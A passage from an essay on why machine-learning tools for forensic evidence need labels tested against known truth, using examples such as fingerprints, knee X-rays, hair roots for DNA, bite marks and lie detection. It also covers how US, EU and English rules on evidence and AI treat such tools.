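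Accuracy on a single pair of prints peaked at 77%, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Prisco's CNN article *Are fingerprints unique?*. Most of the information was in the direction of the ridges, especially near the center of the print. Minutiae, the ridge endings and branchings that examiners rely on, gave results barely better than guessing. A developer who had trained a model on examiners' markings of minutiae would have missed most of the information.

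In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, presented the result as an insight that had eluded experts for decades. Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science in Lausanne, told Prisco that people had documented the resemblance since the early days of fingerprinting, and called the affair "a tempest in a teacup". Guo replied that nobody had measured or used it to this degree. In Live Science's *Forensic scientists have a new fingerprint-matching tool in their arsenal*, he also complained that reviewers had first rejected the paper on the grounds that everyone knew each print was unique. Forensic experts, he said, then claimed to have known about the similarity all along.

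Simon Cole, who has written books on the history of fingerprinting, said of the headlines that finding similar prints doesn't refute the claim that no two are exactly alike. He also expected the tool to have little use, because police usually record all ten fingers. Ralph Ristenbatt, a criminalist at Pennsylvania State University, thought it might eventually help to connect prints from different places.

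The study's limits lie in its images and accuracy, not in its labels, which are about as good as labels get. Guo and colleagues used clean prints and excluded the smudged and partial ones that criminals leave behind. If the program were 77% accurate on both same-person and different-person pairs, and police compared one print with 1,000 innocent suspects, it would flag about 230 of them. It would also miss the culprit 23% of the time. Guo and colleagues expect several prints per person to help, and suggest that a list of 1,000 could shrink to about 40. They say the system is not fit to be deciding evidence in court, and warn that it might lead police to wrongly investigate some demographic groups more often than others.

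### Asking the patient

Some labels become available later, or come from someone other than the expert. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a five-point scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the scale could be missing damage inside it. A model trained on radiologists' grades would probably miss any damage the scale misses.

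Mullainathan (2021) presented a study of this question that he did with Emma Pierson and colleagues. They trained a network to predict, from a knee X-ray, how much pain the patient reported in that knee, on a scale from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). They trained it on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 other people.

Black patients in the test group had pain scores 10.6 points worse than those of the other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Some of the pain that the grade left unexplained therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee.

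The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. Networks trained on a racially diverse group explained about 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. A network trained on the same label and the same number of images, but without any Black patients, explained 2.3 times as much as the grade did.

Pierson and colleagues still used the radiologists' work, training the network to predict the grade and 18 other X-ray features as secondary targets to steer it toward medically relevant features. The main target was pain, and they chose among versions of the network by how well each predicted pain. This is a sensible way to use expert labels of uncertain value, because the labels can help the model learn without defining the right answer.

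The network still predicted individual people's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Nobody knows which features it used, which matters because networks can use unexpected clues in these images. Dartmouth Health describes how Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague trained networks to "predict" from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. The networks used differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and when the researchers removed one clue, the networks tended to use another. According to Healthcare in Europe, the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the images for the pain study.

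Pierson and colleagues had checked for such clues and found no sign that their network depended on a particular clinic. It also predicted pain better than the grade did, even within racial groups. This makes a shortcut less likely, though Hill's results suggest that such checks can miss one. Pierson and colleagues also calculated that replacing the grade with the network's prediction could double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. Only a trial could show whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

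### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Mullainathan also gave an example of an outcome that misled developers. To find the sickest patients for some health programs, developers trained models to predict how much care people would use or what it would cost. These figures come from records, not from doctors' opinions about who is sick. But Black patients in the United States have worse access to care, so they use less of it than equally ill white patients.

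Suppose one patient needs ten visits to a doctor but makes only six, while another needs eight and makes all eight. A model that predicted visits perfectly would rank the second patient as sicker. Better accuracy would not help, because the mistake is predicting visits instead of need. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that using costs to measure need may put Black patients at a disadvantage.

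### Hair roots that went to the DNA laboratory

Airlie and colleagues reported near-perfect scores for HairNet, their hair classifier, but those scores don't measure how often a root labeled "suitable" yields DNA. A crime laboratory in North Carolina has data on how accurate such judgments can be.

Admire, Carson and colleagues, who worked at the laboratory, looked up the results for the roots that its examiners sent for DNA testing between 2008 and 2017. Examiners sent a root only if they thought it might give a profile.

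| Growth phase noted by the examiner | Roots sent | Gave a full or partial profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing (anagen) | 184 | 99 | 54% |
| Just stopped growing (catagen) | 53 | 17 | 32% |
| Resting (telogen) | 660 | 177 | 27% |
| Not recorded | 432 | 127 | 29% |
| All | 1,329 | 420 | 32% |

If a model had imitated these examiners perfectly, about two thirds of the roots it called suitable would have given no DNA profile. The figure would differ in a laboratory with other rules, so it doesn't give HairNet's accuracy, but it shows that a model can match examiners' labels and still be poor at predicting which roots will give a profile. Roots from casework may also be harder to test than roots from volunteers, since all five of the growing or recently growing roots that the researchers used as a comparison gave profiles.

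The laboratory then tried a different label. A dye called hematoxylin turns cell nuclei, which contain the DNA, dark red or purple, so an examiner can count them. Three of 11 resting roots with one to ten nuclei gave a DNA profile, compared with eight of nine roots with 11 to 20 nuclei. The laboratory now requires at least 11 nuclei. A person still counts the nuclei on a slide, but researchers had checked the counts against the DNA results.

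How much the change helped is less clear. Admire and colleagues compare the earlier 32% with 58% (14 of 24 roots) after the change. But the 32% is the share of roots that gave profiles, while the 58% is the share with enough DNA to continue the analysis. The National Institute of Justice's *Hair Root Staining* (2022) later reported a 69% success rate. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on which result the laboratory counts as a success.

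These records also leave out the roots that the examiners rejected, so nobody knows how many of those would have given a profile. A model trained on the tested roots would learn only which of the roots the examiners chose succeed. In the validation study, none of the four roots without visible nuclei gave a profile, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 53%. Developers could fill this gap by testing a random sample of rejected roots, preferably from volunteers' hairs because the test destroys the root.

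DNA yield has another limit as a label. Shed hairs, which are common at crime scenes, are harder to test than plucked ones. *An evaluation of the RapidHIT™ ID system for hair roots* (2024) reports that 90% of plucked hairs with more than 100 nuclei gave a full or nearly full profile. Four of nine shed hairs gave a low partial profile, and the other five gave no profile. A model trained mostly on plucked hairs could therefore overestimate the DNA yield of hairs from crime scenes.

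The result also depends on the person. In *Short tandem repeat (STR) genotyping of keratinised hair Part 2*, McNevin, Wilson-Wilde and colleagues recovered at least ten matching genetic markers from one donor's hair and never more than two from another's. A developer should keep all of a donor's hairs in either the training data or the test data, because a model might otherwise learn to recognize donors. Laboratory methods also change. In *Rootless hair as a reliable source of forensic genetic information*, Kapp, Wanket and colleagues (2026) work with hairs that have no root. Whether a hair is "unsuitable for DNA" therefore depends on the laboratory method as well as the hair, so the label should record the method and the date.

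### Convictions as labels

A verdict is a court's judgment about what happened, even though it comes later and goes on record as an outcome would. Developers of lie detectors have nonetheless used verdicts as outcomes. In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues labeled 59 people "deceptive" if a court had found them guilty and "truthful" if it had acquitted or exonerated them. Their best system matched 83% of the labels. They acknowledge that this measures deception only if the trial outcomes were correct.

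*LegalEye* (2025) applies the idea to videos in three languages and reports detection rates of 97% for English, 85% for Spanish and 86% for Tagalog. Its developers also assumed that the verdicts were accurate. They labeled a guilty person's clip "deceptive" even if the person was discussing something unrelated, on the theory that the speaker was hiding guilt.

A verdict is still people's opinion, based partly on the same faces and voices that the model analyzes. *LegalEye* cites research showing that jurors judge credibility from nonverbal behavior and that a defendant's race, gender and social status influence them. If jurors tend to convict people who fidget, more of those people will be labeled "deceptive", and a model can learn to associate fidgeting with lying even if the two are unrelated. Visual features contributed most to the English results, as one would expect if liars look different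 or if the people jurors disbelieve look different. The 97% result is consistent with either explanation.

Acquittals are even weaker labels, because jurors should acquit whenever they have a reasonable doubt. The *LegalEye* collection includes O. J. Simpson's trial. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted him of two killings, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths. Whether his denials were labeled truthful or deceptive would depend on which verdict was used.

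Verdicts have another flaw as labels for forensic methods, because the examiner's testimony may have influenced them. Until DNA cleared Keith Harward, a dataset labeled from verdicts would have recorded his teeth as the source of the bite marks in his case, and the dentists who testified against him would have appeared to be right.

Developers can avoid this problem by asking whether the outcome would have been the same if the examiner had given the opposite opinion. A DNA test on a root passes this check if the laboratory tests the root whatever the examiner concludes. Harward's conviction may well fail the check, since nobody knows what his jury would have done if the dentists had excluded him as the biter.

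### When nobody can find out the truth

Many old cases have no record of the cause and no outcome that could reveal it. In an article for Warwick Business School, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, who helped study the hospital that tried five AI tools, says that where objective information isn't available, sufficiently expert people should do the labeling and check it, using their profession's standards. That doesn't help when the standards are in doubt, as they are for bite marks.

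A developer who has only opinions should at least keep all of them, including "inconclusive". For the bloodstain from a cough, a model trained on all the answers could then predict that most analysts would answer "inconclusive", instead of giving an 80% probability of impact. This stops the developer from adding confidence that the analysts didn't have, though it doesn't correct the answers that were wrong.

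Developers can also narrow the label to something that people can observe or record. Tomisaka, Chushi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental investigation of hair type classification method using deep learning*, worked on screening for human hairs at crime scenes where animal hairs are mixed in. The person who collects a hair can record whether it came from a person or a dog. For old bloodstains, a program could report the number of stains, their sizes and how far they spread, without giving a cause. The developer can check these labels by measuring again. But a reader who believes that small drops mean a gunshot will still draw that conclusion from the measurements.

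The developer can also keep the opinions as labels and describe the output as a prediction of opinion. The developer can test a claim such as "About 37% of analysts would call this an impact" by asking more analysts. Such a model could help a laboratory find cases its staff will disagree on, or show trainees how their answers differ from their colleagues'. The output needs a description that is hard to shorten, because within a few citations reviewers were calling volunteers who bit into wax "perpetrators". Putting "Share of analysts who would answer 'impact'" beside the number on the screen is safer than explaining the number in the manual.

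Sometimes the right decision is not to build the model. If a method has failed its tests and its users want to know the truth, a prediction of what examiners would say has little honest use in a case. Even if examiners carry on without the model, building it could do harm, because it would add a second, similar opinion and people may mistake the agreement for confirmation. The money would do more good in an experiment with known answers.

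The table combines the three states of a method from the first section with whether the developer can get the truth for enough realistic cases.

| State of the method | Can the developer get known causes or outcomes? | What to train on | How to describe the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and failed | Yes | Known facts only | Research into whether the evidence contains the answer | New bites in skin, labeled with the true biter |
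| Tested and failed | No | Nothing; don't build the model | | Dentists' opinions from old bite mark cases |
| Works, but less well than claimed | Yes | Known facts, with opinions as secondary targets at most | A prediction of the fact, with an error rate from realistic cases | Bloodstains made on several surfaces; hair roots tested for DNA |
| Works, but less well than claimed | No | All the opinions, including "inconclusive" | A prediction of what examiners would say, with their measured error rate beside it | Bloodstains from closed cases |
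| Never properly tested | Yes | Nothing until a black-box study has measured the examiners' accuracy, or known facts from the start | Depends on the result | The class characteristics of toolmarks, using marks from known tools |
| Never properly tested | No | Only features that people can observe or measure | A description, with no conclusion about the cause | The color of a tongue's coating, without a diagnosis |

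A developer should apply the table to one judgment at a time, because a single profession's judgments can belong in different rows. A hair examiner may decide whether a hair is human, whether its root will give a DNA profile, and whether it could have come from the suspect. The developer can get the first answer from whoever collected the hair and the second from a DNA test. For the third, the developer needs enough hairs from known people to find out how often two people's hair looks the same.

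## What courts and regulators require

Suppose a developer trains a program on forensic dentists' opinions about bite marks, and it agrees with the dentists on every test case. The program is as accurate as its labels, so it could be wrong half the time. It could still have a good manual, an explanation for each answer and consistent output. A rule that covers only the software would allow this program. To exclude it, a court or regulator has to require evidence that the labels are correct.

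### Daubert and Rule 702

For most of the twentieth century, American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which allowed evidence based on a scientific technique once the technique's field generally accepted it. In bite-mark cases, judges usually treated forensic dentistry as the relevant field, so the people who used the method also vouched for it.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method themselves and suggested several factors to consider, usually counted as five. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it required the same of judges when experts rely on experience. The developer of the bite mark program could offer some evidence on every factor.

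| Daubert factor | What the developer could offer | What would test the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone has tested the method | A test on thousands of cases that dentists labeled | A test on bites in skin where researchers know the biter |
| Peer review and publication | A paper in a journal of forensic dentistry | Review by scientists from outside the profession |
| Known or potential error rate | 0%, measured against dentists' answers | The share of wrong answers when the biter is known |
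| Standards for using the method | Fixed software and a written procedure | Rules, based on known cases, for when the program must not answer |
| General acceptance | Approval from dentists, with whom it always agrees | Acceptance by researchers who study marks in skin |

A judge who looked only at the middle column could decide all five factors in the developer's favor. *Daubert* gives the judge good grounds to demand the evidence in the right-hand column, but someone in court has to notice that the 0% is a rate of disagreement with dentists.

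Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four conditions for expert testimony. The testimony has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that each condition is more likely than not met. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe.

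The amendment should help a defendant who challenges the bite mark program. One of the program's "principles" is that skin records the shape of teeth, and the prosecution would have to show that this principle is reliable. However, Rule 702 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't expressly require a test on known cases. It also binds only the federal courts. States have their own rules, many of them similar, and try most of the violent crimes in which bite marks become evidence.

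### How one decision became many

In *People v. Marx*, the 1975 case that led courts to accept bite-mark evidence, a California court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from their bites. It allowed the testimony anyway, partly because the marks were unusually clear and the jurors could compare the photographs and casts for themselves. Later courts often cited the decision without mentioning these reservations.

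If one court examines a method and admits it, and nine others admit it because an earlier court did, a prosecutor can cite ten decisions. The number of decisions is then weak evidence that the method works, for the same reason that nine examiners taught the same rule provide little more evidence than one.

Other features of American law make this chain hard to break. *Kumho Tire* lets judges skip a reliability hearing in ordinary cases where they can properly take the method for granted, and decades of use make skipping it seem reasonable. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), federal appeals courts overturn a trial judge's decision about an expert only if the judge abused their discretion. A defendant without money may also be unable to hire an expert to explain what is wrong with the method.

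Courts follow precedent for good reasons. They could not function if every trial began by rearguing whether DNA identifies people, and defendants in similar cases should get similar treatment. But an earlier decision is only as reliable as the evidence the court had at the time. The 2009 and 2016 reports on forensic science gave judges reasons to reconsider earlier decisions, though judges could still rely on those decisions without doing so.

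A developer could try to take advantage of this by describing the program as a faster way to do a comparison that courts already allow. The program would then have the same legal standing as the method that produced its labels.

### What judges have excluded

Federal and state judges have rejected some experts who relied on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes two of these cases. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He couldn't remember what he had typed and couldn't explain how Copilot worked or what sources it had used. The court asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found the calculations untrustworthy.

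The bite mark program would have none of these faults. Its developer could keep every input, and the program would give the same answer each time.

*Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case, is more useful because the judge objected to more than a lack of explanation. The expert could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. He did understand the other tool, which rated patents on features such as the number of inventors, but the judge still found his use of it unreliable. He had given the features equal weight, and nothing connected them to a patent's value. The judge called the number of inventors a "dubious" indicator of value. A judge could likewise ask a bite-mark expert what connects a gap in a bruise with a missing tooth.

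Requiring the program to be explainable would not necessarily reveal that it relies on a false rule. In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarized for its members, Feigenson and Carney propose that an explanation should reflect what the system actually did, make sense to its audience and be detailed enough to justify the output. "The program excluded this suspect because the bruise has a gap and he has all his teeth" could be faithful, clear and detailed, and could persuade a jury more than an unexplained answer would, even though the rule about gaps is false.

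### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it's unclear whether it applies when there is no expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. According to National Law Review, AI forensic tools can be admitted under the general rules on relevance and authenticity without a true reliability hearing.

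The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a person said it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings on proposed Rule 707. Commenters disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to Williams (2026), in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the proposal dealt with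 speculative future needs. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

Many commenters also found the wording too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free markets, observed that "machine-generated evidence" taken literally would include a computer printout. It also warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and their lawyers, similarly thought courts would read the words "the court may admit" as "authorization, not as a hurdle" (quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence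 707*, 2026). This seems a fair worry about the first draft, because a party could have used it to submit a printout in place of an expert who can be questioned.

Some people wanted standards specific to machines. One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) quotes the objection that readers should not have to translate the vocabulary of human expert witnesses into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied in effect that separate standards would make no sense. If an expert has to prove that a tool is reliable, a party who offers the tool's output without an expert should have to prove the same thing.

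### The revised draft

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, but kept the four conditions. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

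The draft's official note lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing side have access
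- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why the process works.

Most of these concern the software or access to it. The item about validation comes closest to testing the labels, but the bite mark program would still pass if the judge counted agreement with dentists as validation. Independent evaluation has the same weakness, since a second group of dentists could be independent of the developer and still share the profession's mistakes. Representative data wouldn't help either, because a collection could include people of every age and skin color and have an unreliable label on every photograph.

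The note warns about "inaccuracy or bias built into the underlying data", and a careful judge could apply that to labels. It also takes a sound approach to results that nobody can explain. Courts should usually exclude them, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing a low error rate in validation studies. The note would cover the bite mark program if it added that the error rate should come from cases where somebody established the answer without relying on an examiner.

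Even a perfect Rule 707 would often not apply, because a prosecutor would probably present the bite mark program through a dentist, whose expert testimony Rule 702 would govern. The proposal mainly prevents parties from avoiding Rule 702, and can't correct how courts apply it.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School has proposed a different solution (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal deals well with the police officer's testimony, but it works less well for the dentist's because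 Rule 703 lets experts rely on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably do so. Dentists may well consider it reasonable to rely on a program that always agrees with them.

As of December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft. In May, the committee decided to consult technology experts before going further, and the revised text would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

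### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, cite serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. They list the main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability.

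This ban applies regardless of how well a program scores, so it would stop even one that agrees perfectly with the people who labeled its training faces. Under the recitals, software is an emotion recognition system only if it infers an emotion, such as happiness from a smile, and not if it just detects the smile.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't apply to a program that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is generally legal but "high-risk", which means developers have to meet a list of requirements.

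The high-risk category also includes lie detectors and AI that police and prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A bite mark program may not belong there, because its developer could say that it produces evidence and does not evaluate its reliability. A program that only prepares material for a person to assess may also be exempt, and a hair laboratory might claim this exemption for software that sorts roots before an examiner looks at them.

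Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from and how they labeled and cleaned it, and to look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The better reading of "free of errors" is that a label must be correct for the program's intended purpose, which is to find out who made the bite, though a developer could argue that it only has to record correctly what the dentist said. The Act doesn't require developers to test labels against known truth.

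Another provision of Article 10 may be more useful. It requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. The bite mark developer would have to write something like "a dentist's verdict represents whether the suspect made the mark". An inspector who read that sentence would know what evidence to ask for. However, for most high-risk uses, including policing, the developer assesses its own compliance, so the first person to read the sentence may work for the developer.

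None of these data duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including policing. For AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A company selling software that analyzes tongue images might therefore have until 2028 to document who labeled its training data.

### Validation in England and Wales

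The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had legal force in England and Wales since October 2023. It applies to activities the regulator has specified, and software counts as part of the method that the laboratory has to validate. The laboratory first works out what the police and courts need from the method, then sets criteria for success, tests the method on suitable material and reports the results, including the method's limits. A vendor's marketing material isn't enough, because the laboratory has to show that the method works when its own staff use it.

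This procedure could reject the bite mark program if the need stated in the first step is to find out who made a bite, because agreement with dentists can't meet that need. But if the stated need is to reproduce a competent examiner's conclusion, the program passes with a perfect score.

For methods that rely on interpretation, the regulator's older, non-statutory codes put more emphasis on whether staff were competent and whether their results were compatible with those of other competent staff. Laboratories could show this by having a second examiner repeat the work without knowing the first result, or by taking tests. The risk is that the second examiner may make the same mistakes as the first.

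If a laboratory breaks the code, the judge may take the failure into account but can still let the jury hear the result. The code works mainly through inspection and accreditation before a case reaches court, so defendants don't each have to find and pay for an expert to expose the same fault.

### American guidance on AI

US agencies have published mostly general advice. The Justice Department's December 2024 report on AI and criminal justice covers forensic analysis and favors testing tools before using them and keeping people responsible for the results. Both are sensible, but an examiner who reviews the output of a program trained on examiners' labels will tend to approve its mistakes. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report.

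NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks lists validity and reliability among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. It uses an international definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values or "the values accepted as being true". The bite mark program would count as accurate under the second part of that definition, because it reproduces verdicts that dentists accept as true. A laboratory buying AI would do better to follow the stricter criteria in NIST's reviews of forensic methods.

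### How high the bar should be

The case for a strict rule starts with cross-examination. A lawyer can ask a dentist how often he has been wrong and see whether he struggles to answer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules concedes that a program's output may be harder to attack, and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if no expert is there to answer questions. If that is difficult, the judge has to do more to check the evidence before trial.

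Opponents of a strict rule can reply that it would exclude the more accurate evidence. A court might insist on an error rate below 1%, which even a perfect score on the bloodstain study's known cases could not establish. The jury would then hear instead from an analyst, who may well make more mistakes than the program. A strict rule for AI alone also discourages honesty about error rates, because a developer who measures one gives the other side something to attack, while an examiner whose accuracy nobody has measured can rely on precedent.

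This argument is strong for a program whose error rate has been measured on cases where the true answer is known, but much weaker for one that its developer has compared only with examiners. A bloodstain program that disagrees with 5% of analysts' labels could still be wrong more often than the analysts.

Courts could avoid choosing between a strict rule and a lenient one by requiring the same evidence of accuracy from people and programs. Rule 702 already allows this, since its conditions don't depend on whether a person or a computer made the comparison. If the prosecution offers a bloodstain program, the judge can ask how the program and the analyst did on the same stains of known cause, and prefer the one with fewer errors. If it offers a bite mark program with a dentist to explain it, the judge can ask for both their results on bites where the biter is known. Without such results, the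 judge should exclude both the program and the dentist.
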